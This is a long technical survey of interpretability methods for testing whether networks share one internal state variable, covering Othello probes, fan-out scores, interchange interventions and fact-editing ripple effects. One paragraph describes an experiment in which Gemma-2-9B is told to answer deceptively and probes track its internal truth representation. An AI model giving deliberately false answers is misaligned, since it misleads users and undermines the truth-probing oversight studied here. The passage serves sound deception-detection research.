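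Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama-2 and Mistral. Because probes can pick up spurious correlations, they compared the models with one another instead. They took two models' final-layer activations on the same games and found the linear map that best aligned them. The similarity after alignment ranged from 69% to 97%. They regard this as stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probing. But it is weaker evidence for a state variable, because two networks that receive the same moves can resemble each other without representing the colours of the discs. They also found that the squares with the most similar representations were neighbours on the board, but that concerns the board's fixed layout, not the current position.

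Alignment alone can also create similarity. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained a network on both ordinary Othello and a version with scrambled names for the squares. After rotation, the probe directions for the two games had a similarity of 0.98, but random directions reached 0.68. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" also worked on variants of Othello with different rules, which supports the 2023 labels.

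### Counting dimensions

Probing square by square assumes that the network codes each square separately, when it might have a single code for whole boards. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, found a way to distinguish the two that doesn't depend on a probe. They generated sequences from five independent hidden processes and merged the five outputs at each step into one of 432 tokens, so that nothing in the input showed there were five. The state of each process consists of three numbers with a fixed total, so only two can vary freely. Separate codes for the five processes need

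$$5 \times (3 - 1) = 10$$

dimensions. A joint code, with a number for every combination, needs $3^5 - 1 = 242$.

Shai and colleagues then counted how many dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations. A joint code should need 135, and separate codes should need 10. The count fell from about 100 in the untrained network to 11 during training. That network had only 120 dimensions, too few for the joint code, but networks with up to 480 dimensions gave similar results, which is stronger evidence. They also varied one process at a time. The dimensions for the five processes added up to 14, while all five together occupied 12, so the separate codes overlapped only slightly.

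Transformers seem biased towards separate codes, even when these make predictions less accurate. When random tokens replaced some of the real ones, separate codes lost information useful for prediction, but the networks still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions early in training. They used more dimensions later only if the noise was strong enough.

Counted the same way, separate codes for the Othello board need 124 dimensions: two for each of the 60 playable squares and one for each of the four central squares, which are never empty. These fit easily into Othello-GPT's 512 dimensions, but a joint code for every possible board would not. The test shows how a network encodes a state, but not whether the network uses it. In these experiments, each process's state also corresponds exactly to a part of the next-token prediction, so the state probably fails the "emergent" condition.

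### Readable but unused

Even a probe that passes every control may have found something the network doesn't use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) studied two-layer transformers trained on nested brackets, where each closing bracket must match the latest one still open. On harder versions of the task, a probe's estimates of nesting depth had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth, but removing the directions the probe relied on did not reduce the network's accuracy. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a random link. The network may still make some use of depth, since further edits suggested that these directions help the closing bracket attend to its partner.

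Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined which parts of a successful probe direction affect behaviour. They gave Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. An existing truth probe separated true from false statements almost perfectly at layer 20. They broke that layer's activations into 16,384 features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few feature directions. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe, and separately by how strongly small changes in them affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though random lists would share fewer than one on average.

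Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. But removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's output about five times as much as removing the shared ones. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the difference in flipped answers was smaller, at 12.2% for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only ones.

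Removing the whole truth direction flipped 18.1% of the model's answers, so the model does use it. But the features most closely aligned with a probe can be a poor guide to how the model uses the variable. A set of 16 features chosen for both how strongly they fire and how well they align flipped 17.6% of the answers, nearly three times as many as the 16 best-aligned features. These results come from one layer of one model, but they are a reason to test the whole direction before drawing conclusions from its parts.

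## Testing whether one variable feeds many computations

A direction in the residual stream can pass every probing control, and editing it can change an answer, even if the network uses it only for that answer. This is true of every counter in the version of network H that has a separate flawless counter for each query. The fan-out test distinguishes separate counters from a single shared one by checking whether the part of the network that matters for one query also matters for the others.

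### The procedure

Suppose the ring network also answers a fourth query: what colour is the cell directly opposite? The test then has five steps.

1. List queries that depend on the same state but need different calculations. Two wordings of one question count as a single query.
2. Choose pairs of inputs whose states give different answers to every query. Trips that end in cells 4 and 9 will do, since even the cells opposite them differ in colour (yellow and green).
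3. Take one query at a time and find the smallest set of directions, at one layer, whose values switch the answer when copied from the second trip into the first. Use only that query in the search.
4. Copy the same set of directions while the network answers each of the other queries.
5. For every query that responds, trace the consumers. Copy the new values into the input of one later component at a time and leave the rest of the network with the old ones. A component is a consumer if this moves the answer.

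A simple score summarises steps 3 and 4. For query $q$, let $L_q$ be the logit of the second trip's answer minus the logit of the first trip's answer. If $p$ is the query that located the directions, their effect on $q$ is

$$S_{pq} = \frac{L_q(\text{first trip, edited}) - L_q(\text{first trip})}{L_q(\text{second trip}) - L_q(\text{first trip})},$$

which is 0 if the edit does nothing and 1 if it has the full effect of changing the trip. The fan-out score of those directions is the sum over queries, $F_p = \sum_q S_{pq}$. With four queries it is about 1 for a private copy and about 4 for a fully shared variable. Here is an invented set of results:

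| Directions found with | Colour | Landmark | Distance | Opposite colour | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Landmark | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Distance | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Opposite colour | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

The average is 9.2/4 = 2.3, but the rows are more informative because they show that three queries share a variable and distance has its own counter. Step 5 might show that both colour queries go through the same neurons, in which case the shared variable serves three queries through two consumers. The result should include the number of queries and the number of consumers, along with the score for the same number of random directions.

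### What can imitate fan-out

The main danger is duplicate copies, such as four separate counters, because an edit along a probe's direction can change them all, making them look like one variable. Searching with one query at a time helps, but the search can still include the other counters unless it must keep the set small. A stricter test is to look for directions that change one answer and leave the rest alone. If they exist, the queries don't fully share the variable at that layer. They may still share something earlier, since four counters could all start from a single total of clockwise steps.

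A generic "topic" signal can also look like a shared variable. Suppose one direction means only "this is a question about the ring", and every lookup needs it. Removing it ruins all four answers, so an ablation would suggest a fan-out of four. But it has the same value in every trip, so copying it from one trip to another changes nothing, and its score is 0.

A coarse signal is harder to rule out. A direction for "the trip ended in the second half of the ring" would push the answers for cell 4 partway towards those for cell 9. The remedy is to include pairs that the signal can't separate, such as cells 2 and 4, which are in the same half but differ on all four queries.

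### Why many tasks should favour one copy

Training for correct answers need not favour a shared variable, because separate copies can give the same answers. In *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) prove that a preference for simple solutions can still favour sharing once there are enough tasks. They treat inputs and states as strings of bits, each +1 or −1. Any function of these bits can be written as a weighted sum of products of bits, and its *degree* is the number of bits in the longest product, so $x_1x_2x_3 + x_4$ has degree 3.

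A *flat* solution computes an answer directly from the input. A *hierarchical* solution first computes a representation $\Phi$ and then applies a function $g$ to it. The cost of a solution is the sum of the degrees of its parts. For a single task, the cheapest flat solution $h^*$ never costs more than a hierarchical one:

$$\deg(h^*) \le \deg(g) + \deg(\Phi).$$

The reason is that a representation of the whole state usually includes things that one answer doesn't need.

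With $n$ tasks, flat solutions pay for each task from scratch, while the hierarchical solution pays for $\Phi$ only once. Zhang and colleagues show that sharing then saves at least

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \deg(h_i \mid \Phi) - d^2,$$

where $d$ is the number of bits in the state and $\deg(h_i \mid \Phi)$ is how much the degree of task $i$ falls when the calculation starts from $\Phi$. The $d^2$ is the most that $\Phi$ can cost, since it has $d$ outputs of degree at most $d$. If the state has four bits and each task becomes two degrees simpler, the bound reaches zero at eight tasks and guarantees a saving from the ninth. Sharing may win earlier if $\Phi$ costs less than the maximum.

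A simple shared representation might still be a scrambled version of the state. If the tasks are sampled uniformly from all possible functions, every reversible recoding of the state is equally simple on average. But if tasks that are simple functions of the true state come up more often, then with unlimited tasks the simplest representation recovers the true bits, though their order and signs may differ.

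These theorems need strong assumptions. The network must find the solution with the lowest total degree, but real training only tends towards simple functions. The architecture must also suit the tasks, because a function that is simple for one set of building blocks can be complicated for another. The recovery theorem requires a few tasks that output a single bit of the state, which conflicts with the "emergent" condition, although Zhang and colleagues conjecture that such tasks are often unnecessary. Finally, each state must produce exactly one input, but many Othello games lead to the same board and many trips end in cell 4, so the theorems don't directly cover the examples in this debate.

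Another argument compares how many dimensions a network needs to store one shared copy of a mechanism or many separate copies. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (Christensen, Ray and colleagues, 2026) considers 20 data sources that share one mechanism. It builds on Shai and colleagues' finding that transformers can store independent parts of a state side by side. If the shared mechanism takes 10 dimensions and each source needs five of its own, separate copies take 20 × 15 = 300 dimensions, while a single copy takes 10 + 20 × 5 = 110.

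### Seven tasks and one map

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested the prediction about many tasks on 5,075 real cities with populations above 100,000. Each city has a position on a flat map and a random ID number, and a six-layer transformer receives only the IDs. The training questions cover seven tasks, which are finding the distance between two cities, the compass direction from one to another, the angle that three cities form, the area that three cities form, the perimeter of a shape with cities at its corners, whether a city lies inside such a shape, and whether two line segments cross.

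Park trained some networks on one task and others on two or three, then compared how they represent the cities. For each network, a table records how similar its activations are for every pair of cities. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) scores how closely two networks' tables match, with 1 for a perfect match. Pairs of networks trained on one task each scored as low as 0.48, while every pair in the main comparison of two-task networks scored above 0.84. In the later layers, networks with no task in common averaged about 0.85, whether they were trained on two tasks or three. No network learned the crossing task when trained on it alone, but networks did learn it alongside any other task, perhaps because the other task supplied positions they could use.

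More tasks therefore led to more similar maps, as the theory suggests. But these scores compare different networks, and two networks could match closely even if each had a separate copy of the map for every task.

Park's next experiment tests sharing inside one network. It adds 100 invented cities in the middle of the Atlantic, called Atlantis, to a network that has already learned all seven tasks. The network trains on 100,000 questions about these cities from a single task, mixed with older questions so that it doesn't forget the rest of the world. It then has to answer questions about Atlantis from all seven tasks.

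This is a strong test of fan-out, and it doesn't require locating the variable first. If every task reads a city's position from the same place, then training on enough angle questions to determine that position should also correct the answers about distance and area. If each task has its own map, the training will update only the angle map. The network can't have memorised the other answers, because its earlier training never mentioned Atlantis. A signal that only identifies the topic couldn't produce them either, because a numerical distance depends on where the city is.

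For tasks with numerical answers, Park measured improvement as

$$\frac{\log(e_0/e)}{\log(e_0/e_{\text{old}})},$$

where $e_0$ is the error on Atlantis before the lessons, $e$ is the error after them, and $e_{\text{old}}$ is the original network's error on ordinary cities. The result is 0 for no improvement and 1 if the network handles Atlantis as well as the rest of the world. Angle lessons led to significant improvement on all the tasks. Distance lessons improved distance and nothing else.

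Adding distance to another task even made the results worse. Park tried all 21 pairs of tasks, and every pair that clearly did worse than the better of its two tasks alone included distance. A linear probe trained on 4,000 ordinary cities also misplaced Atlantis by nearly ten times as much when distance was one of the two tasks. The location of Atlantis does not explain this, because a network that had Atlantis in its original training data placed it as accurately as any other region. A network with about four times as many parameters had the same problem with distance.

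Angle lessons did spread to distance, so the distance task must use at least part of what those lessons changed, rather than a map entirely its own. Park's explanation is that training on distance stores new cities in directions that the other tasks don't use, even if the network uses a shared map to answer questions about old cities. The evidence for this is correlational and comes from small networks. It suggests that when a lesson spreads, that is strong evidence for a shared variable, but a lesson may fail to spread because of how the network learns, even if the variable is shared.

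### One function in ten programming languages

Programs are a natural place to look for sharing in large language models because the same calculation recurs in many programming languages. Christensen and colleagues treated the function as the state variable and the languages as its different uses. Each prompt described a function and a language, then ended with the same formatting instruction. Once the model had read the whole prompt, they blocked its attention to the description, so any correct program had to rely on what the model had stored at the final instruction. They tested 26 models on 310 problems, and the models best at coding kept much of their ability.

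To change one function $f$ into another, $f^*$, they edited the stored state $Z$ by adding

$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}_{\lambda}\left[\,Z(f^*, \lambda) - Z(f, \lambda)\,\right],$$

where the average covers every language $\lambda$ except the one in which the model has to write. For instance, an edit built from Java, C, Haskell and others, but not Ruby, should turn a Ruby program that adds up a number's digits into one that multiplies them. If the model had a separate copy of each function for each language, such an edit would have little reason to work.

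It did work in three transformers, including two of Google's Gemma 4 models, and in a recurrent network. The result was usually close to that of an edit built from the target language itself. Adding a function edit and a language edit together often produced the right program from a prompt that named neither the function nor the language. Adding a third edit, for recursion or iteration, was much less reliable. None of this worked in Pythia-6.9B, an older model with little training on code.

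The edits used only four functions, all about the digits of a number, and the prompts that supplied and received an edit described the functions in identical words, which probably helped. In an experiment that doesn't depend on shared descriptions, Christensen and colleagues showed a model a program, saved the state at the final instruction, and inserted it into a prompt that contained no program and asked for one in a different language. For states that had already passed the blocking test, this produced a correct program in 93–100% of cases, depending on the model. Without the inserted state, the models never succeeded.

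Averaging states over languages can also remove part of the variable. One invented function adds 1 to every digit before summing them. In the larger Gemma model, the average state for this function produced a plain digit sum in all ten languages, although states from single programs gave the right function in 42 of 50 cases. The state also depends partly on the language. An edit for iteration taken from Haskell made Gemma write Java in a Haskell-like style, which it didn't do when asked in words to use iteration.

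The same researchers built a small artificial version to see what kind of training produces a shared variable. Each training sequence has one of three functions, which sets the pattern of symbols, and one of eight languages, which sets the tokens that stand for them. In one function, for example, every third symbol is usually the sum of the previous two, modulo 3. The researchers trained some transformers that could attend only to the latest eight positions and others that could attend to everything. Both kinds predicted the next token almost as well as possible. When the researchers combined the function edit and the language edit, the networks with limited attention passed 99% of the tests and the others passed 9%.

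That gap is not evidence that the networks with full attention lack a shared variable. They can attend to the description at any point, so they have little need to store a summary at the end. With the description blocked, they passed only 8% of the tests, even when the prompt had specified the right function and language. Similarly, the edits largely failed in the language model Mistral-Small-3.2 at the location where they had worked in Gemma. A low fan-out score therefore applies only to the location where the investigator measured it.

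### One belief behind two predictions

A shared variable should change each answer by the right amount, which is hard to check when the answers are whole programs. In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) chose a problem where probability theory gives the exact amount. They trained 45 transformers, each with 4,051 parameters, on groups of three symbols in random order. One symbol, the parent, has the value + or − with equal probability. The other two, its children, each match the parent's value with probability $p$, which is 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 depending on the set of symbols.

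After seeing one child, the network has to predict the parent and the other child. Both predictions depend on the same quantity, the probability that the parent is +. They are linked by

$$2P(\text{child is }+) - 1 = (2p - 1)\,\bigl(2P(\text{parent is }+) - 1\bigr).$$

If $p$ is 0.8 and the first child is +, the parent is + with probability 0.8. The right-hand side is then 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the other child is + with probability 0.68.

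Mohammadpour and Franke found a direction in the residual stream that represents which way the evidence points. Adding different amounts of it shifted both predictions, and the pairs of probabilities stayed close to this equation. We wouldn't expect that if the added signal merely disturbed both predictions. The two predictions therefore seem to use the same variable, although two predictions sharing a variable in a tiny network is weak evidence about larger networks.

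The variable also carries less information than a probability, since it distinguishes only +, − and "the children disagree". A rescaling step just before the output makes the prediction more confident when two children agree. For one set of symbols, the researchers never trained the network to predict the parent after both children. The same direction worked for those symbols too, but the network was underconfident when the children agreed.

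### Fractured, duplicated and unused representations

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary training tends to produce a "fractured entangled representation". "Fractured" means the network has several versions of one concept and uses them in different contexts. "Entangled" means things that should be independent affect one another. Entanglement can resemble fan-out because editing one part of the representation changes many answers, but the edit won't consistently change them to the right values.

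Kumar and colleagues' main example is a pair of small networks that draw the same picture of a skull by computing each pixel's colour from its position. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. The second was trained by the usual method to copy the first one's output. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and changing certain individual weights alters a feature such as the height of the mouth while the picture remains a skull. In the trained copy, symmetry appears only at the output, and changing a weight usually distorts the two sides differently.

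The trained copy learned only one picture, and Zhang and colleagues' theorem favours a flat solution when there is a single task. The copy is therefore weak evidence about networks that learn many tasks. Kumar and colleagues also cite GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. It correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in three trials out of three, but gave ten as the total for three chickens, two ducks and four geese every time. They infer that GPT-3 used different algorithms for the two sums, but a single adding mechanism that received a wrong number in the second case would produce the same answers.

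The evidence of duplication is stronger for how language models store facts. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested facts such as the capital of France in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. They followed OLMo-3-7B through 105 stages of training. If all formats used the same stored copy of a fact, a model that knew the fact in one format and could generally handle a second format should also know it in the second. This prediction failed in 47.9% of the 1,031 cases they could test, and in 50.3% of cases for a 32-billion-parameter model.

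They also searched for the attention heads and neurons behind each combination of fact and format. The search favoured sets whose removal impaired accuracy on that combination, whose activations could restore the answer when the prompt hid the subject, and which had little effect on other facts or formats. In a typical case, removing the set for facts about countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B reduced accuracy on its own combination by 29–89%, but changed accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, by at most 8%. In the fan-out table, this pattern would appear as high values on the diagonal and low values everywhere else.

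Because the search rewarded separation and covered all the layers, it may have found late components that each turn a shared fact into an answer in one format, rather than separate copies of the fact. The training results don't depend on the search, but a fact could also fail to carry over because the model was still weak at the second format. These facts are also stored permanently in the weights, whereas the model has to compute a state variable from each input.

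*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) studied a state that the model works out from its input. The researchers placed unrelated words on a grid or along a line and gave language models a random walk from word to neighbouring word. As the walk went on, the models' activations for the words came to reflect the layout. The models could continue the walk correctly when they answered directly after it, but often failed when chat formatting tokens came between the walk and the answer.

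The researchers then tested a second use of the same layout. After the walk, they gave the model examples of a rule, such as "name the word two steps down", and asked it to apply the rule to a new word. On a 4×4 grid, the models were right about 40% of the time. Guessing a neighbour seen in the walk would score about 33% on a one-step rule. Some models scored above 75% when the prompt included each word's coordinates, so an inability to learn the rule doesn't explain all the failures. The grid was also less distinct in the activations for the words in the examples than for the same words in the walk.

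Lepori and colleagues call a representation *inert* in a context if the network doesn't use it there. In the open models, whose activations the researchers could examine, the layout of the words was easy to find and predicted the next step of the walk, but the models made little other use of it. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 models, since replaced by newer systems, did better when the words lay along a line but failed on grids. The two Gemini models made almost no mistakes when the prompt gave them the coordinates.

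## Editing the variable and checking every answer

A fan-out score shows how many answers respond to a variable, but it averages over many edits, so it can be high even when the answers after one edit contradict each other. If the network uses a shared record of the state, the answers after any single edit should all be true of the same altered state. On the ring, an edit from cell 4 to cell 9 should give yellow, the tower and three steps. If the network gives yellow and the tower but four steps, it is still getting the distance from something other than the edited variable.

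### Making the edit

The experimenter first picks an altered state and a way to write it into the activations. Copying the variable's values from a trip that really ended in cell 9 has the advantage that the network itself produced those values. The other common method is to add a vector,

$$x' = x + \alpha d,$$

where $d$ is the direction for the new state and $\alpha$ sets the strength. This can create states that no input would produce, but $\alpha$ needs tuning. Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, ran into trouble at both ends of the range. One of Baldwin's networks had learned from games in which each player favoured a corner of the board, and the edit was meant to change the favoured corner. A moderate edit could change the top move, but the old favourite stayed ahead of the other legal moves. A stronger edit gave all moves similar probabilities,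 legal or not. The strength should therefore be settled on one set of inputs and the results reported on another.

The edit also has to come after the network has computed the variable and before later components use it. Probe accuracy is only a rough guide to which layers those are. Baldwin's board probes were most accurate at layer 6, but replacing the whole board worked best at layers 4 and 5. The token position matters too, and in Othello the usual choice is the latest move, because the network makes its prediction there.

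The next step is to query the network, including some questions that need a further calculation. For example, the colour of the cell directly opposite should change from yellow to green. An edit that only raised the score of the word "yellow" would get the current cell's colour right but the opposite cell's colour wrong. The queries should also include some whose answers shouldn't change, such as the number of steps in the trip, which doesn't depend on which cell the variable holds.

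Finally, the experimenter repeats the test with random edits of the same size, at the same layer and position. Almost any large disturbance will change some answers, so the experimenter compares how often the random edits and the targeted edit produce the answers for cell 9. Beckmann and colleagues' "teleportation" of the taxi network to another intersection is a targeted edit of this general kind.

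### Scoring the answers

The standard score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA. The experimenter writes down a simple causal model of the task, in which the steps determine the cell, and the cell and the query determine the answer. They copy the variable from a source input $s$ into the run on a base input $b$, make the same swap in the causal model, and count how often the two answers agree. For query $q$ and $n$ pairs of inputs,

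$$\text{IIA}_q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[N_q(b_i \leftarrow s_i) = A_q(b_i \leftarrow s_i)\big],$$

where $N_q$ is the network's answer, $A_q$ is the causal model's answer, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If the two agree on every allowed swap, the causal model is a *causal abstraction* of the network.

Averaging IIA over queries hides whether the answers fit together. A stricter score counts an edit as a success only if every query comes out right:

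$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \prod_{q} \mathbf{1}\big[N_q(b_i \leftarrow s_i) = A_q(b_i \leftarrow s_i)\big].$$

When ten queries each have an IIA of 90%, $C$ depends on how the failures are distributed across edits. If all the queries fail on the same edits, $C$ is also 90%. If the failures are independent, $C$ is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. If every edit fails on exactly one query, with the failures spread evenly across the queries, $C$ is zero because no edit produces a coherent state, even though the average IIA is still 90%.

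The average also counts answers that did not need to change as successes. Across the 132 ordered pairs of different cells on the ring, an edit that does nothing would score 55% on the landmark query, because most cells have no landmark ahead, and 27% on average across the colour, landmark and distance queries. Its $C$ would be zero, because no two cells share all three answers.

When $C$ is low, it helps to count how many edits left answers that all fit a single cell, even the wrong one. If an edit aimed at cell 9 moves every answer to cell 8, the edit missed its target, but the answers still seem to share one variable. Network H would give answers that fit no single cell. If edits work on some inputs but not others, the pattern of failures may show where the network relies on local rules.

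### Flipping discs in Othello

One Othello edit tests many answers, because each empty square poses its own question about whether a move there is legal. Li and colleagues used their nonlinear probe to make the edit. They adjusted the activations at the latest move in small steps, each chosen to bring the probe's reading closer to a board with one disc flipped. If the altered board has $N$ legal moves, forming a set $L$, and $T$ is the set of the network's top $N$ predictions, the error is the number of illegal moves in $T$ plus the number of legal moves missing from it:

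$$e = 2\,(N - |T \cap L|).$$

Over 1,000 positions that legal play can reach, the average error was 0.12 with the activations edited and 2.68 without the edit. Over another 1,000 positions that legal play cannot reach, it was 0.06 with the edit and 2.59 without it.

Because both sets have $N$ members, every wrong move in $T$ means a correct one is missing, so the smallest possible error above zero is 2. An average error of 0.12 therefore means that at most 6% of the edits had any error, so the all-queries-correct score was at least 94%. For the unreachable boards it was at least 97%. Those boards are the harder test because no history leads to them, so a network that had only learned which moves tend to follow which histories would have no basis for its answers.

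Nanda and colleagues got equally good results with a simpler edit. They found linear directions for "mine" and "yours" and added the right one to the residual stream at each layer, which gave an average error of 0.10. They repeated the test late in the game, where the network sometimes computes legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board. The error was only 0.112, compared with 1.988 without an edit, so the final prediction uses the board there too. Edits to a related variable, which records the discs that the latest move flipped, worked less well. They reduced the error from 1.686 to 0.486, so up to 24% of cases could still contain mistakes.

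Li and colleagues also edited one square at a time in a network's internal representation of the board and measured how the probability of the top move changed. In the network trained on random legal games, the squares that affected this probability were almost exactly those that made the move legal.

This error measure depends on the ranking of moves and ignores their probabilities, so a newly legal move can count as correct while remaining much less likely than the others. Baldwin notes that Nanda's first edits had this problem. The results are strong evidence that the legality of different squares depends on one board, but all the queries are about legality because the network can't answer any other kind.

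An edit can also change more than the intended variable. In one of Baldwin's examples, flipping the corner disc A1 from white to black should have left the legal moves unchanged, but the network gave a low probability to the legal move B4. Baldwin's probes showed that B2 had flipped too, because the directions for A1 and B2 overlap. The network's answers were right for the board the edit had produced, though not for the intended one. Baldwin couldn't tell whether the overlap was in the network or in the probe, which may have picked up a correlation between neighbouring squares. Probing the whole board again after each edit would at least catch such cases.

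### Why one layer may not be enough

Li and colleagues edited the activations at layer 4 and again after every later layer, five edits in all. After a single edit, later attention heads can still copy information from earlier moves, where the original board is intact, back into the residual stream. Nanda and colleagues also found that the predictions changed only when they edited enough layers. They suggest this is because contributions from earlier layers remain in the residual stream, and because later components may compensate for the edit, as in self-repair.

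Repeating an edit at several layers makes it more likely to work but harder to interpret. An edit near the output may change the answers directly, and if every layer is edited, it's unclear which edits mattered. A successful edit at one middle layer is better evidence that the rest of the network reads the variable from there. Baldwin achieved this in individual cases with a newly trained Othello network. In one case, a single edit after layer 4 flipped two discs and produced nearly the ideal set of moves.

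Baldwin also replaced the entire board at once. The board probe is a matrix, so its pseudo-inverse can convert any desired board into a vector of activations. Baldwin replaced the whole stream after a chosen layer with that vector, about 28,000 times in all. When the swap came too early, the network mostly rebuilt the real board from the list of moves, and when it came too late, the new vector lacked intermediate results that the network needed for choosing moves. At layers in between, the network still separated legal from illegal moves well, even though the swap had wiped out anything in the stream that the board probe didn't capture.

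The results differ when the edited variable is one that the board representation depends on. After layer 1, Baldwin reversed the direction that represents whose turn it is. The board representation didn't change immediately, but over the next few layers the network rebuilt it from the other player's point of view, with some mistakes. In one example, the predictions were nearly right for the new player but included two illegal moves. An experimenter who scored only the moves would record a partial failure. Reading the board representation as well shows that the edit changed a later variable in an orderly way, and that the errors probably came from the rebuilding.

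### Crossing out a digit in Sudoku

In May 2026, Kniazev and Fijalkow applied a narrower version of the test to their Sudoku network, which represents whether each digit is already present in each row, column and box. For each of 300 puzzles, they took one state and the state one placement later. If the placement put a 7 in a cell, for example, they copied the three components for a 7 being in that cell's row, column and box from the later state into the earlier one. The network should then stop proposing a 7 for that cell.

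The edit had its largest effect at layer 4, where it lowered the score of the original placement by about 25, from an average of 16.8. The top choice changed in more than 99% of cases. The new top choice was a valid placement in 76% of cases at layer 3 and 73% at layer 4. Kniazev and Fijalkow take this as a sign that the edited state remained coherent.

The evidence for coherence is weaker in the Sudoku experiment than in the Othello one. The Sudoku experiment checked the new choice against the *original* board, so another 7 in the same row could count as valid even though the edit should have ruled it out. Every placement that is legal after the edit was also legal before it, so a check against the altered board could only give the same score or a lower one. The paper also reports no random edits for comparison. They were needed because the network's top choice is apparently easy to change.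 Edits at the three earliest layers also changed it in 95–99% of cases, although the representation of rows, columns and boxes doesn't appear until layer 4, according to the paper.

The same edit could support a much stricter test. A Sudoku cell shares its row, column or box with 20 others, so writing in a 7 should lower the score for a 7 in all of those that are still empty and barely change it elsewhere on the board. If the edits passed this test, they would show that the network applies one record of the digit wherever the rules require it.

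### Facts with consequences

A language model has no board to check its answers against, but a fact about the world can serve a similar purpose. Suppose an experimenter edits a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. If the model stores the tower's location in a single variable and uses it to answer other questions, it should now put the tower in Italy, name the Tiber as the nearest major river, and give walking directions from the Colosseum to the tower. Researchers call these changes *ripple effects*. The tower's height and the Louvre's location should stay the same.

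This version of the test needs more preparation than the ring does. The model must already have learned that the Tiber runs through Rome, or it will fail the river question whatever the edit does. It must also be able to draw the inference, which the experimenter can check by stating the altered fact in the prompt and asking the same questions. If the model answers correctly from the prompt but wrongly after the edit, the edit didn't change whatever the inference uses. The experimenter should also leave out questions without a clear answer, such as whether a tower in Rome would still have been built for the 1889 World's Fair in Paris.

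An edit can fail to change related answers for more than one reason. "The Eiffel Tower is in France" is itself a common statement, so a model may have stored it separately from the statement about Paris. Elhelo and colleagues found that models often seem to store a fact separately for different question formats, which makes this plausible. Their results also suggest that an edit could work for one wording and fail for another. Even so, a model could store its facts in scattered copies and still keep one shared record of a situation it works out from the prompt, such as who is in which room in a story. To test for that record, the experimenter can edit the activations for the story's current state and ask several questions about who can see or reach whom.

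### Edits that switch on unused pathways

An edit may put the network into a condition that never occurs naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how this could produce a false success. In their example, a layer receives four numbers and has three neurons, and the output is "A" if any neuron fires and "B" otherwise. On natural inputs only the first two neurons ever fire. The third computes

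$$\text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4),$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The natural B inputs are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and the difference of means between A and B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

Adding that difference turns both B inputs into A, which is a perfect score. For the second input, the first neuron fires, as it does for some natural A inputs. The first input becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and only the third neuron fires, with a value of 0.5. Here the edit works through a neuron that plays no part in any natural decision, so it gives little evidence about how the network normally recognises A.

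It is hard to avoid unnatural activations completely. If the natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$, combining one coordinate from a point on the edge with the other coordinate from a different edge point can give a point $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre. Grant and colleagues found that three common editing methods all moved activations away from their natural distribution, but they argue that many such departures are harmless because later layers ignore some directions. Whether a departure matters depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support.

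The paper suggests checking which neurons fire after an edit, and moving the edited activations back to the nearest natural region to see whether the effect survives. In the paper's example, the effect disappears. The paper also recommends testing edits in several contexts. In an extended version of the example, the edit looks clean until a separate context signal passes 0.75, when the network switches to a third answer, C. On natural inputs, the network never answers C when the signal is below 1.

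Checking many answers gives some protection against edits that work only by activating a pathway the network doesn't normally use. Such a pathway could easily flip one yes-or-no answer. It is much harder to see how it could produce the exact set of legal moves in 97% of unreachable Othello positions unless the network were computing legal moves from the altered board.

### Mappings flexible enough to fit anything

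The other main objection concerns how the experimenter finds the variable. In *distributed alignment search*, a computer learns a transformation of the activations, usually a rotation, such that copying a few of the transformed coordinates gives the answers that the causal model predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the transformation can be any reversible function, almost any network matches almost any algorithm for its task. The proof assumes that the network solves the task, that each layer preserves all the information about the input and can lead to every possible output, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables. Then a complicated enough transformation can, in effect, recover the input from the activations and produce new activations that give whatever answer the algorithm requires.

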